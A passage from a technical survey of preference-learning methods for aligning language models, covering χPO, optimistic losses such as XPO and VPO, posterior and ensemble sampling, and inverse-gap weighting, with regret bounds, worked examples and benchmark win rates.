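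V(π_tar; r⋆) − V(π̂; r⋆) ≤ constant · [R e^(2R) √(C₁(π_tar) log(M/δ)/n) + β C₁(π_tar) + R² e^(4R) log(M/δ)/(βn)].

With the best β, the number of comparisons needed grows like C₁/ε². The best β depends on the target's coverage, which is unknown to the learner. Setting β proportional to 1/√n instead makes the number needed grow like C₁²/ε².

χPO also asks less of its oracle than RPO does. The proof uses the fitted policy only through its prediction error on comparisons like those in the data, so a learning oracle is enough. RPO's SFT term calls for something closer to an optimization oracle.

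For language models, C₁ can be very large because it is at least e^KL, where KL is the target's divergence from the reference policy. Xu and colleagues measured divergences of 9 to 12, which would make C₁ at least 8,000 to 160,000. At ε = 0.05, C₁/ε² is then at least three million, before the factors for R and the size of the class. With datasets of the usual size, the theorem is informative only about targets much closer to the reference policy.

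Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with those of a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
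| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of one to two points. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to bad settings. This is partly expected, because the same β is a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO. A developer who can tune β and stop training early would gain much less from χPO.

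The method also depends on a reward function being able to represent the annotators' preferences. None can if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, a natural aim is to find a policy that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues constructed two problems in which the data cover such a policy well, yet every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them, no matter how many comparisons it uses.

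### Criticism and later variants

The strongest objection to χPO is that its guarantee requires the reference policy to have generated the responses, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Developers often train small models on responses from larger ones. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. When another model generated the responses, the χ² penalty measures distance from the wrong policy and may permit responses that the data hardly cover.

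Barla and colleagues object similarly to RPO, which needs a baseline that the data cover. This requirement is easier to satisfy because the preferred responses always meet it: a response can't be more than twice as common among them as in the data overall. RPO needs only samples of these responses. The reference policy still enters RPO's bound through KL(π_tar ‖ π_ref), but that term is divided by √n.

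Their own method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into several subsets and trains one DPO-style model on each. During generation, it favours responses that have reasonable probability under all the models. This takes several training calls instead of one, but they can run in parallel, and each trains only a small set of added weights. The guarantee covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, not neural networks. In experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, PEPO improved on DPO.

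Other researchers have kept the single call and changed the loss again. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to settings that require privacy or robustness. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses a different divergence to stop the probability of preferred responses from falling, and reports less over-optimization than DPO on TL;DR with an eight-billion-parameter model. It is harder to choose between RPO and χPO from their original experiments, which used DPO as the main comparison and did not test the two methods against each other.

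## Can optimism be written into the training loss?

Changing one sign in the RPO loss makes it optimistic. RPO adds a term that favours models that assign high probability to baseline responses. An optimistic learner penalizes that probability instead, retrains after each round of comparisons, and generates the next responses with the new model. Each round then needs one training run instead of a search for the most favourable reward.

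Two groups proposed writing optimism into the training loss in May 2024. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, and *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO.

### The XPO and VPO losses

With a penalty in place of the confidence set, the optimistic problem is

max over r, max over π, of λ[V(π; r) − V(π_base; r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r).

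For each fixed r, the best policy is π_r. The bracket then equals the average of β log Z(x) minus the baseline's value, and the DPO substitution removes Z(x) as it did for RPO. Dropping a constant leaves a loss to minimize:

L_opt(π) = L_DPO(π) + λβ · average of log π(y|x) over baseline responses y.

RPO's derivation swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which can fail when the reward class is non-convex. With optimism, both operations are maxima, so their order doesn't matter and the loss matches the original problem for any reward class.

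XPO and VPO share this loss but collect their data differently:

- XPO draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The reference responses also serve as the baseline.
- VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Its baseline is a fixed "calibration" policy that the developer chooses.

Xie and colleagues warn that when β is small, a learner that draws both responses from the current policy can explore too little, even if the reference policy covers good responses.

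The added term, or bonus, lowers the probability of baseline responses. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other responses become more likely. The likelihood term still penalizes responses that clearly lost their comparisons, so the freed probability goes mainly to responses with little evidence against them. A policy that rarely gives baseline responses corresponds to a reward function under which some other responses are much better.

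### One round

Take the three responses A, B and C again, but suppose that C lost both of its comparisons with A, which happens 7% of the time even if C's true reward is 1. Let β = 0.2, and suppose the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3 and the baseline always outputs A. The best candidates all have r(B) = −0.4, and their scores are as follows.

| r(C) | Log-likelihood | Best policy's KL-regularized advantage | Total when λ = 3 |
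|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −67.93 | −0.19 | −68.51 |
| 0 | −68.69 | −0.07 | −68.89 |
| 1 | −69.93 | 0.78 | −67.58 |

Without a bonus, the learner picks r(C) = −1, and its policy answers C 0.6% of the time. With λ = 3, the learner picks r(C) = 1, and its policy answers C 99% of the time.

The policy therefore almost certainly draws C, the baseline gives A, and an annotator compares them. The learner adds the result to its data and refits. If C wins, the lead of r(C) = 1 over r(C) = −1 grows. If C loses, r(C) = −1 moves narrowly ahead and the learner returns to A. With a larger λ, the learner keeps trying C through more losses. At λ = 10, it would take eight more losses in a row for the learner to return to A.

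Plain online DPO has no such bonus and explores only through the randomness of its policy. Xie and colleagues proved that this exploration can fail even with two possible responses. When β is below about 0.087, for some reference policies, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds has an error of at least 1/8. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

### The guarantees

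Write J(π; r) for the KL-regularized advantage of π over the baseline, and J(r) for its largest value over all policies. In round t the learner fits r_t and uses its best policy, π_t. The regret in that round is

J(r⋆) − J(π_t; r⋆) = [J(r⋆) − J(r_t)] + [J(π_t; r_t) − J(π_t; r⋆)].

The fit maximizes L(r) + λJ(r), and r⋆ is one of the candidates, so J(r⋆) − J(r_t) is at most [L(r_t) − L(r⋆)]/λ. This is small because a wrong reward rarely fits the data much better than the true one. The remaining bracket is the amount by which r_t overestimates the value of the policy the learner is about to use. If the overestimate is large, r_t will fit the new comparisons poorly, and this can happen only a limited number of times when the reward class has limited complexity. The argument also holds for approximate fits, since a fit that misses its maximum by e adds at most e/λ to the regret.

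For XPO with M policies in the class, the best policy over T rounds has an error of at most

constant · (R + V) e^(2R) · √(C_cov · log(MT/δ) · log²T / T),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The class must contain the optimal policy, and V is a bound on β|log(π/π_ref)| for every policy in it. C_cov is the coverability of the class. To compute it, choose the data distribution that best covers all the policies at once, then take the largest ratio between any policy's probability of a response and that distribution's. The reference policy doesn't enter this definition. With two responses, C_cov is at most 2, even where online DPO fails.

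If rewards are linear in d features, the number of comparisons grows like R²e^(4R)d²/ε², ignoring logarithms. Researchers often shorten this to d²/ε² by treating R as a constant. For 20 features and ε = 0.05, d²/ε² is 160,000. The omitted factor, R²e^(4R), is about 55 at R = 1 and 12 billion at R = 5.

XPO's proof also covers responses generated token by token and any multi-step task in which actions have deterministic outcomes. With random outcomes, the identity that links a policy's probabilities to its rewards no longer holds for each trajectory.

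Cen and colleagues bound VPO's total regret with linear rewards. Over T rounds, it is at most of order

e^(2C + C/β) · √(κdT),

where C limits the length of the reward's parameter vector and κ is the largest ratio between the calibration and reference policies. Average regret per round therefore falls like 1/√T, as it does for standard bandit algorithms with numerical rewards. But the exponential factor is about 160,000 at C = 1 and β = 0.1. Since online DPO can fail for a time exponential in 1/β, this bound doesn't establish that VPO avoids the same problem.

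### Removing the exponential dependence on the reward range

The factor e^(2R) comes from comparing good responses with bad ones. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and the learner compares each with a reference response whose reward is 0. They win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. The learner needs about 500 comparisons of each before the difference in win rates exceeds one standard error. If the learner compares the two directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and four comparisons are enough for the same precision.

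*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a weakness of existing algorithms and not just of their analysis. XPO always draws its second response from the reference policy. Once the current policy is much better than the reference, it wins nearly every comparison, so the results give little information about how to improve it further.

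Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent in stages. In each stage, a fixed policy supplies the second response while the learner trains for T rounds. A random mixture of the policies from that stage then becomes the opponent for the next one. SE-POPO also changes the bonus, from the policy's estimated value to its estimated win rate against the opponent:

λ · average of σ(β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]),

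with y from π and y′ from the opponent. The learner adds this to the log-likelihood and maximizes the sum.

Each stage brings the learned policy's win rate close to that of the best response. While the opponent is still weak, the best response beats it nearly every time. The learned policy must then win well over half its comparisons, so its reward is higher than the opponent's by at least a constant. About R stages are enough to produce a strong opponent. From then on, the learner can use a lemma about any response y whose reward is at most 1 above that of the opponent's response y′. If y⋆ is the best response,

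r⋆(x, y⋆) − r⋆(x, y) ≤ 20R · [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

A small error in win rate now means a small error in reward, with a factor of 20R in place of an exponential.

The resulting number of comparisons is of order dR⁷ log(M/δ)/ε². At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, far below XPO's 12 billion. However, d has a different meaning here, because Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes win probabilities are linear in d features of a response pair, whereas XPO's bound of d²/ε² assumes linear rewards. The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T and the best policy to have a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy.

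The full bonus requires fresh samples from the model during training. Chen and colleagues found this too slow, so they dropped the part that depends on y and kept the average of σ(−β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]). Like XPO's bonus, the remaining term lowers the probability of recorded responses, but its effect levels off as the probability falls. They proved that dropping that part makes little difference when β is small.

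### Bonuses that depend on the data

The bonuses above don't measure directly how much the learner already knows about a particular pair of responses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add such a measure in an algorithm called DEPO. They represent each response by the average of a frozen language model's final-layer activations, compressed to 512 numbers. For a pair with feature difference ψ, the uncertainty is

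b = c · √(ψᵀ Σ⁻¹ ψ),

where Σ adds up ψψᵀ over past pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. A pair unlike earlier ones has a large b. DEPO adds b to the estimated reward difference inside SE-POPO's win-rate bonus.

Zhang and colleagues bound the regret in win rate. Without further assumptions, the part due to exploration is of order e^(O(S)) d√T, where S limits the size of the reward parameters, so an exponential factor returns. A second bound, meant to be tighter for diverse data, replaces d√T with √(dT/g) plus a term that does not grow with T, where g measures how much the response pairs vary in their least varied direction. This offers no improvement beyond constants and logarithms, because the features have length at most 1, which forces g to be at most 1/d and √(dT/g) to be at least d√T.

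The version that Zhang and colleagues trained also weakens the link between uncertainty and exploration. To avoid fresh sampling, it evaluates the bonus on recorded pairs, for which b is fixed. The model can't increase b by changing its responses, so b affects only the slope of the sigmoid. With their default setting, a typical b is about 0.02, which changes the gradient of a pair's bonus by at most about 2%. As published, the training formula also raises the probability of the recorded second response, whereas XPO and SE-POPO lower it. So it is unclear how much the uncertainty measure contributed to DEPO's results.

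### Experimental results

All four studies trained language models of seven or eight billion parameters for three rounds, with a large batch of comparisons in each round. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the third round.

| Study | Iterative DPO | VPO | XPO | SE-POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | 22.2% | 22.2% | – | – | – |
| Xie and colleagues | 27.3% | – | 29.4% | – | – |
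| Chen and colleagues | 36.1% | – | 38.2% | 40.1% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 36.1% | – | 38.2% | 40.1% | 41.6% |

XPO led DPO by 2 points in its original study, but Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points. DEPO's lead over DPO is much larger than the error margins of 0.6 to 0.7 points that Zhang and colleagues report for their four figures. The differences are smaller on held-out prompts from the training distribution, where DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons, SE-POPO 73.2%, XPO 72.9% and DPO 72.5%.

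The clearest gain came on programming problems, where the feedback source ran both programs and preferred the one that passed more tests. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 58.4% and 15.2% for XPO and 57.6% and 14.5% for DPO. On hard problems, all four methods scored between 8.7% and 9.7%.

Chen and colleagues also used plain DPO to test their argument about weak opponents. After three rounds, the model won 91.2% of comparisons with the starting model when both training responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. They also found that the bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO made responses about 4% longer than DPO's, because lowering the probability of recorded responses encourages longer ones.

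These benchmarks measure the quality of the final model, which can improve for reasons other than better exploration. Cen and colleagues ran a more direct test on a simulated problem with ten responses, averaging the results over 50 runs. With a well-chosen λ, VPO had slightly more regret than the plug-in method during the first 100 rounds and less in the long run, as useful exploration should produce.

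### Is the training call admissible?

XPO and VPO need only one training run per round, and each run resembles a DPO run that engineers already perform. But the biased-likelihood oracle takes a fixed policy as input, whereas XPO and VPO add to their loss the value of the best policy for each candidate reward.

With linear rewards, that value is convex in the parameters because it is a maximum of linear functions. Pessimism subtracts it from the log-likelihood, which leaves a concave objective, but optimism adds it, which can create several separate peaks. The example above has two peaks at λ = 3, since the totals for r(C) = −1 and r(C) = 1 are both higher than the total for r(C) = 0. A gradient method that starts from the ordinary fit at r(C) = −1 would stay there, and the learner would keep answering A.

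Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β shrinks. The loss becomes convex once β is large compared with R. But already at β = R, the optimal policy makes no response more than e^(R/β) = 2.7 times as likely as the reference policy does, so deliberate exploration is hardly needed.

In the 2025 paper that introduced the two sampling oracles, Foster and colleagues proved that the difficulty is not specific to this loss. They study linear-softmax policies,

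π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where φ gives d features of each response and θ comes from a convex set. An algorithm explores properly if every response it submits for feedback is a draw from some policy in this class. It may choose θ using all earlier feedback, but it may not draw many responses and submit only the interesting ones. The final policy can be of any form.

The theorem rests on the randomized exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve 3-SAT. If it holds, no proper algorithm can meet both of these conditions on every problem with R = 1:

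- The amount of feedback is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ.
- The running time and number of sampling calls are polynomial in d, e^(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

The result holds even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class. It concerns numerical rewards rather than comparisons, but Foster and colleagues describe the two settings as closely related.

### Hiding a logic puzzle in the features

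The proof starts from Max-k-DNF. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which is true only if k conditions all hold, such as "v₁ and not v₂ and v₅" for k = 3. The task is to set the variables so that as many clauses as possible are true. Foster and colleagues show that, under the hypothesis, even finding a good approximate solution is hard for the values of k they need.

They turn the puzzle into an exploration problem with one prompt. Each clause becomes a possible response whose features encode the clause's conditions. There is also a null response whose features are all zero. The parameter vector θ represents a setting of the variables, and the true reward corresponds to a setting that makes as many clauses true as possible.

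Every policy puts nearly all its probability on the null response unless θ satisfies a large share of the clauses. Feedback on the null response reveals nothing about the hidden setting, and with a polynomial amount of feedback, a proper learner will almost never submit a clause by luck. So to get useful feedback, it must first find a θ that satisfies many clauses, which already solves the puzzle.

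Extra running time doesn't help enough. With about e^(1/β) draws from the reference policy, a learner could expect to see a clause, but under proper exploration it can't single out that draw and submit it.

XPO is a proper algorithm because it draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, which is the class member with θ = 0. It also needs only a polynomial amount of data in the theorem's setting. Apart from drawing responses, the only substantial work in each round is minimizing the loss. If some method could always do this in time polynomial in d and e^(1/β), XPO would satisfy both conditions and contradict the theorem. So, under the hypothesis, no such method exists. XPO's call therefore fails the test of running in polynomial time on a simple class, here the same linear-softmax policies to which the d²/ε² bound applies.

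Changing the loss can't solve the problem if the learner still explores only with policies from the class. VPO's published guarantee requires an amount of data exponential in 1/β, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem.

### What the theorem leaves open

A learner can explore with policies outside the class. SpannerSampling, an algorithm from the same paper by Foster and colleagues, filters samples from the reference policy before requesting feedback. Its running time depends on how well that policy covers good responses. Foster and colleagues also ask whether training with another regularizer, such as the χ² penalty used in χPO, could produce policies that make efficient exploration easier.

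The theorem is also a worst-case result. Its features encode a logic puzzle built to be hard, and nothing suggests that a language model's features have that structure. Gradient training may find good solutions on typical problems, but no theorem identifies a realistic class of problems where it does.

Training with these losses is practical and often produced a somewhat better model than DPO in the experiments, but the results don't show how close training came to the optimum on which the guarantees depend. A small λ makes the loss easier to minimize by keeping it close to the DPO loss, but it also reduces exploration. Xie and colleagues left the study of the loss's local optima to future work.

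## Can random perturbation replace the confidence set?

The optimistic losses in the last section look for the reward function that promises the most, a search that can be as hard as a logic puzzle. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, replaces the search with a random draw. The learner starts with a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a probability. After some comparisons, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

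probability of r ∝ prior probability of r · e^(L(r)).

In each round, the learner draws one reward function from the posterior, finds the best policy for it, collects a comparison on that policy and updates the posterior.

In the earlier example with three responses A, B and C, suppose C lost both of its comparisons with A. If all six candidate rewards are equally likely at first, the posterior probability is 62% for r(C) = −1, 29% for r(C) = 0 and 8% for r(C) = 1. The learner therefore makes C its clear favourite about once in 12 rounds. A third loss would lower the 8% to under 4%, and a win would raise it to 16%. The learner has no weight λ to tune, but it must choose a prior.

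The method suits only online learning. If C had won both comparisons and no more data were coming, 62% of draws would have r(C) = 1, and the learner would usually take the same gamble as the plug-in method.

### Why one random draw can explore

The analysis of XPO splits each round's regret into two terms. The first is J(r⋆) − J(r_t), which optimism keeps small by searching for an r_t with large J(r_t). The second is the amount by which r_t overestimates the value of the policy the learner is about to use. If r⋆ is drawn from the prior, posterior sampling gives r_t the same distribution as r⋆ given the data, so the first term averages to zero without any search. The second term shrinks as it does for XPO.

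This argument bounds only the Bayesian regret, an average over all the truths that the prior allows. A guarantee for every truth needs another argument, which is easiest to see when rewards are linear in d features, r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩. Let θ̂ be the MLE, and let Σ be the identity matrix plus, as in DEPO, the sum of ψψᵀ over past feature differences ψ. The learner draws

θ̄ = θ̂ + σ Σ^(−1/2) z,

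where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The noise is small in directions that the comparisons cover well and large in the others. If B and C have one feature each, with 100 comparisons for B and 2 for C, the entries of Σ are 101 and 3. The noise in C's reward is then 5.8 times as large as the noise in B's.

Let v be the average features of the best policy minus those of its opponent in the comparison. With high probability, the MLE underestimates the best policy's advantage by at most η√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), for a known η. The perturbation adds normal noise with standard deviation σ√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) to this estimate. If σ = η, the perturbed estimate is at least the true advantage whenever a standard normal variable exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. Optimism in about one round out of six is enough, because it raises the regret bound by only a constant factor.

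The draw also simplifies the computation. An optimistic learner must find the policy that maximizes ⟨θ̂, v⟩ + η√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). In a multi-step task, the square root depends on everything the policy does over the whole episode, so the learner can't plan one step at a time. After a random draw, the learner only maximizes ⟨θ̄, v⟩, which is an ordinary sum of rewards.

### The algorithm for linear problems

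Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, built an algorithm called PR-LSVI on this idea. It applies to tasks with H steps in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and add the noise.
2. Work backward from the last step, estimating future value by least squares and adding noise again. Where the data are too thin for a reliable estimate, use the highest possible value.
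3. Run the policy that picks the highest-valued action at every step, and run the previous round's policy as its opponent.
4. Draw pairs of reward vectors and measure how much they disagree, on average, about the difference between the two trajectories. Request a comparison only if the disagreement exceeds a threshold u.

The previous round's policy is a convenient opponent because it doesn't depend on this round's noise, as the 16% argument requires. Also, if both trajectories came from the same policy, they would become too similar to be worth comparing as that policy became more deterministic.

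Under the Bradley–Terry model the likelihood is concave in θ, so every step takes time polynomial in d, H and the number of actions. According to Wu and Sun, no earlier algorithm for learning from comparisons combined polynomial running time with sublinear worst-case regret, even for tabular problems.

Over T rounds, the total regret is, up to logarithms, at most of order

uT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

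and the number of comparisons is at most of order d⁴γ⁴/u². Here γ² = κ + B², where B limits the length of θ. A smaller threshold u reduces regret but costs more human labels. Looking only at the dependence on T, the threshold u = T^(−b) gives regret of order T^(1−b) and T^(2b) comparisons, for b between 0 and 1/2. Over a million rounds, b = 1/2 gives a regret of order 1,000 with up to a million comparisons, and b = 1/4 gives 32,000 with only 1,000 comparisons. Sekhari and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can get a better exchange rate, even in single-step problems.

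The other factors are much less favourable. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the reward range is H, and κ grows exponentially with H, as in the offline guarantee. At H = 10, κ is about 22,000. Each round is fast, but the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with H. The powers of d are also high. With 20 features, one step and γ = 1, the bound on average regret stays above 0.05 for about two trillion rounds. Much of that number comes from learning transitions, which single-turn RLHF does not involve.

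PR-LSVI doesn't contradict the hardness theorem that applies to XPO, because the noise can push θ̄ outside the set of allowed parameters, in which case the learner explores with a policy outside the class. PR-LSVI also checks every available action at each step, which is impossible if each complete response counts as an action.

### What the general versions assume

For general classes, Wu and Sun propose a second algorithm, PbTS, which draws both a reward function and a model of the transitions from their posteriors. It plans as if both were true and uses the same disagreement rule for requesting comparisons. With no transitions to learn and M candidate rewards, the bound on Bayesian regret becomes

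uT + κ · dim · √(T log M),

up to constants and logarithms. Here dim is the eluder dimension of the reward differences. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of response pairs in which each pair can still surprise a learner who knows the answers to the earlier ones. For linear rewards, it is about d.

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, draw a value function instead, so the learner needs no separate reward function. Their regret also grows like √T, but the theorem needs an enlarged function class that contains everything a posterior could produce. For a finite class, the logarithm of the enlarged class's size can grow in proportion to T, because T comparisons have up to 2^T possible outcomes and each can lead to a different posterior. The regret bound then also grows in proportion to T and no longer guarantees any learning.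 Feng and Fu acknowledge this and note that linear classes avoid the problem.

They also set κ to 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, which hides the exponential factor. κ is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope, which is at most 1/4, so κ must be at least 4. Wu and Sun's value of 2 + e^H + e^(−H) is correct.

| Algorithm | What the learner must be able to do | Regret guarantee |
|---|---|---|
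| PR-LSVI | Fit an MLE, add Gaussian noise, solve least-squares problems | √T for every truth, linear problems only |
| PbTS | Draw exactly from the posterior, plan exactly | √T on average over the prior |
| Feng and Fu | Draw exactly from the posterior, plan exactly, know or estimate the transitions | √T if the enlarged class is simple enough |

The exact posterior draw is a strong assumption. A maximum-likelihood call returns the most probable function, not a random one, and the obvious way to draw from M candidates is to compute all M likelihoods, which oracle-efficient algorithms are meant to avoid. With linear rewards and a suitable prior, the posterior is log-concave and polynomial-time samplers exist, so posterior sampling passes the simple-class test for an admissible oracle. No comparable method exists for neural networks. The draw is also hard to check, because held-out comparisons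 can show that a sampled reward function fits the data, but not that the samples vary as much as they should.

Wu and Sun call the posterior the computational bottleneck of PbTS and suggest approximating it by bootstrapping. Feng and Fu note that approximate draws have performed about as well as exact ones in earlier work, but without a guarantee.

### Ensembles in place of the posterior

In practice, researchers train several reward models from different random starting points and pick one at random whenever the algorithm calls for a draw. With K separate models, each round takes K fits, so 20 models over 500 rounds would take 10,000 fits. To reduce computation, the models can share one language model and differ only in a small output network, or head.

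An ensemble can miss possibilities that the posterior includes. In the three-response example, r(C) = 1 has a posterior probability of 8%. Even if 20 ensemble members were perfect independent draws from the posterior, there would be a 17% chance that none of them had r(C) = 1. No member would then lead the learner to choose C for its estimated reward. Real heads are not perfect draws, and when the shared model is frozen, they can disagree only about features the model already represents.

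*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested such an approximation with double Thompson sampling, which uses a separate random draw to choose each of two responses. This method performed best of those tested and needed far fewer comparisons than passive sampling to reach high performance. The experiments improved the reward model but left the language model that generated the responses unchanged.

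*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains both in a system called SEA. The paper calls exact Thompson sampling for language models "intractable" because the learner can neither draw from the posterior nor find the best response among all possible texts. SEA has 20 heads on a frozen model with 0.4 billion parameters, and a penalty keeps each head close to its random starting weights so that the heads stay different. For each prompt, the language model generates 20 responses. SEA takes the response that a random head scores highest and pairs it with the response whose chance of beating it varies most across the heads. DPO then trains the language model on these comparisons, mixed with about 30% synthetic ones that random heads label. Each round updates the heads on only five batches of past data instead of fully refitting them.

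Liu and colleagues cite a guarantee for ensemble sampling in linear bandits, but it doesn't cover neural networks, a search limited to 20 responses or a language model that changes during training.

The SEA experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, three random seeds and a budget of 50,000 comparisons. An eight-billion-parameter reward model provided the feedback. SEA reached the same win rates as online DPO with two to five times fewer comparisons, and it also beat XPO. In a further test, using a second random head to choose the opponent gave the best responses during training, which is what a live service would want, while choosing the most uncertain opponent gave a better final model.

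*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger ensemble, adding 100 members to a nine-billion-parameter reward model while increasing its size by less than 5%. Its algorithm drops the random draw and picks, from 16 responses, the pair on which the members disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 simulated comparisons, it matched an offline method that used 200,000. The offline method neither explores nor updates continuously, so the tenfold saving combines the effects of both. The thousandfold saving projected for a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

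### AERO: paying only for the uncertain prompts

SEA chooses which responses to compare, but not which prompts to pay to have labeled. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses the ensemble to choose the prompts as well, which is much the same role as Wu and Sun's threshold plays. For each prompt, each of the 20 heads votes for the best of 20 responses, and the algorithm splits each batch of 128 prompts by how much the votes agree. It sends the prompts with scattered votes to the feedback source, choosing pairs in nearly the same way as SEA, and labels the rest with the ensemble's average prediction. AERO also discards pairs for which the heads predict a preference probability close to one half.

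The experiments used prompts from UltraFeedback and the same feedback source as SEA. COPO, one of the baselines, adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 at the end of training, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
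| COPO | 12.5% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30 to 40% fewer comparisons than SEA. Its win rate was clearly higher only on the Qwen model, where the standard errors are 0.4 points for AERO and 0.2 for SEA. The eight-billion-parameter results come from a single run. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, those larger models scored about the same as their starting model, with 17.2% for AERO and 17.7% for online DPO, compared with 17.0% for the starting model.

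Saving labels requires more computing. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, three runs took about 160 GPU-hours with AERO, 170 with SEA and 67 with online DPO. Most of the extra time goes into generating 20 responses per prompt and running the ensemble.

The votes carry useful information. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the feedback source at random, the average win rate was lower at every budget tested for both versions. But the heads can agree and still be wrong. In a check of 6,381 synthetic labels, the feedback source agreed with only 76.4%, even though AERO had picked the pairs on which the ensemble was most confident. AERO never trains the ensemble on the synthetic labels, so these errors affect the language model but don't make the heads more confident in their mistakes.

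## Can exploration from comparisons be reduced to plain regression?

An ensemble takes extra computing because the learner needs many models to judge how uncertain it is. With inverse-gap weighting, the learner fits a single reward function, as in the plug-in method, and then picks responses at random, giving lower probability to those with lower predicted rewards. It never forms a confidence set or draws from a posterior.

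### Turning predictions into probabilities

With ordinary rewards, the learner picks one of K responses and sees a score between 0 and 1. Let r̂ be the fitted function and ŷ the response with the highest prediction. Every other response y gets probability

p(y|x) = 1 / (K + γ[r̂(x, ŷ) − r̂(x, y)]),

and ŷ gets the rest. A larger γ means less exploration. If the predicted scores of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the probabilities are:

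| γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Simchi-Levi and Xu trace the rule to a 1999 algorithm by Abe and Long for linear rewards. Foster and Rakhlin extended it to general reward classes in *Beyond UCB* (2020). Their algorithm, SquareCB, takes its predictions from an online regression oracle.

The rule limits the loss from exploration. The predicted loss from y is its gap times its probability, which is always below 1/γ, so the total predicted loss from exploration in a round is less than K/γ. The rule also lets the learner detect mistakes. Suppose γ = 100 and the learner predicts a score of 0.5 for B, whose true score is 0.8. The learner loses about 0.2 in most rounds, but it tries B in 7.7% of them, and each trial adds 0.09 to the oracle's total squared error. If that total can't exceed 5, the mistake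 lasts about 720 rounds.

In general, whatever the true rewards are, the expected regret in a round is at most

(γ/4) · (expected squared error of r̂ on the chosen response) + 2K/γ.

If E bounds the oracle's total squared error over T rounds, the best γ gives a total regret of at most √(2KTE). For a class of M functions, E can be of order log M, and the resulting rate of √(KT log M) is the best possible. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the guarantee holds for any sequence of prompts, even one chosen by an adversary.

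Using one fit also avoids the failure Foster and colleagues constructed for RegCB, because any single function in their example ranks the responses correctly on at least 999 of 1,000 prompts.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Researchers call the version with comparisons a contextual dueling bandit. For each prompt, the learner picks two of K responses and sees which one wins. Work from 2015 offered either an optimal algorithm that was too slow to run or a fast one whose regret grew like T^(2/3). *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) gives an algorithm that is both fast and optimal in T, given an online regression oracle.

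Define the edge of y over y′ as 2P(y beats y′) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The best-response regret in a round is

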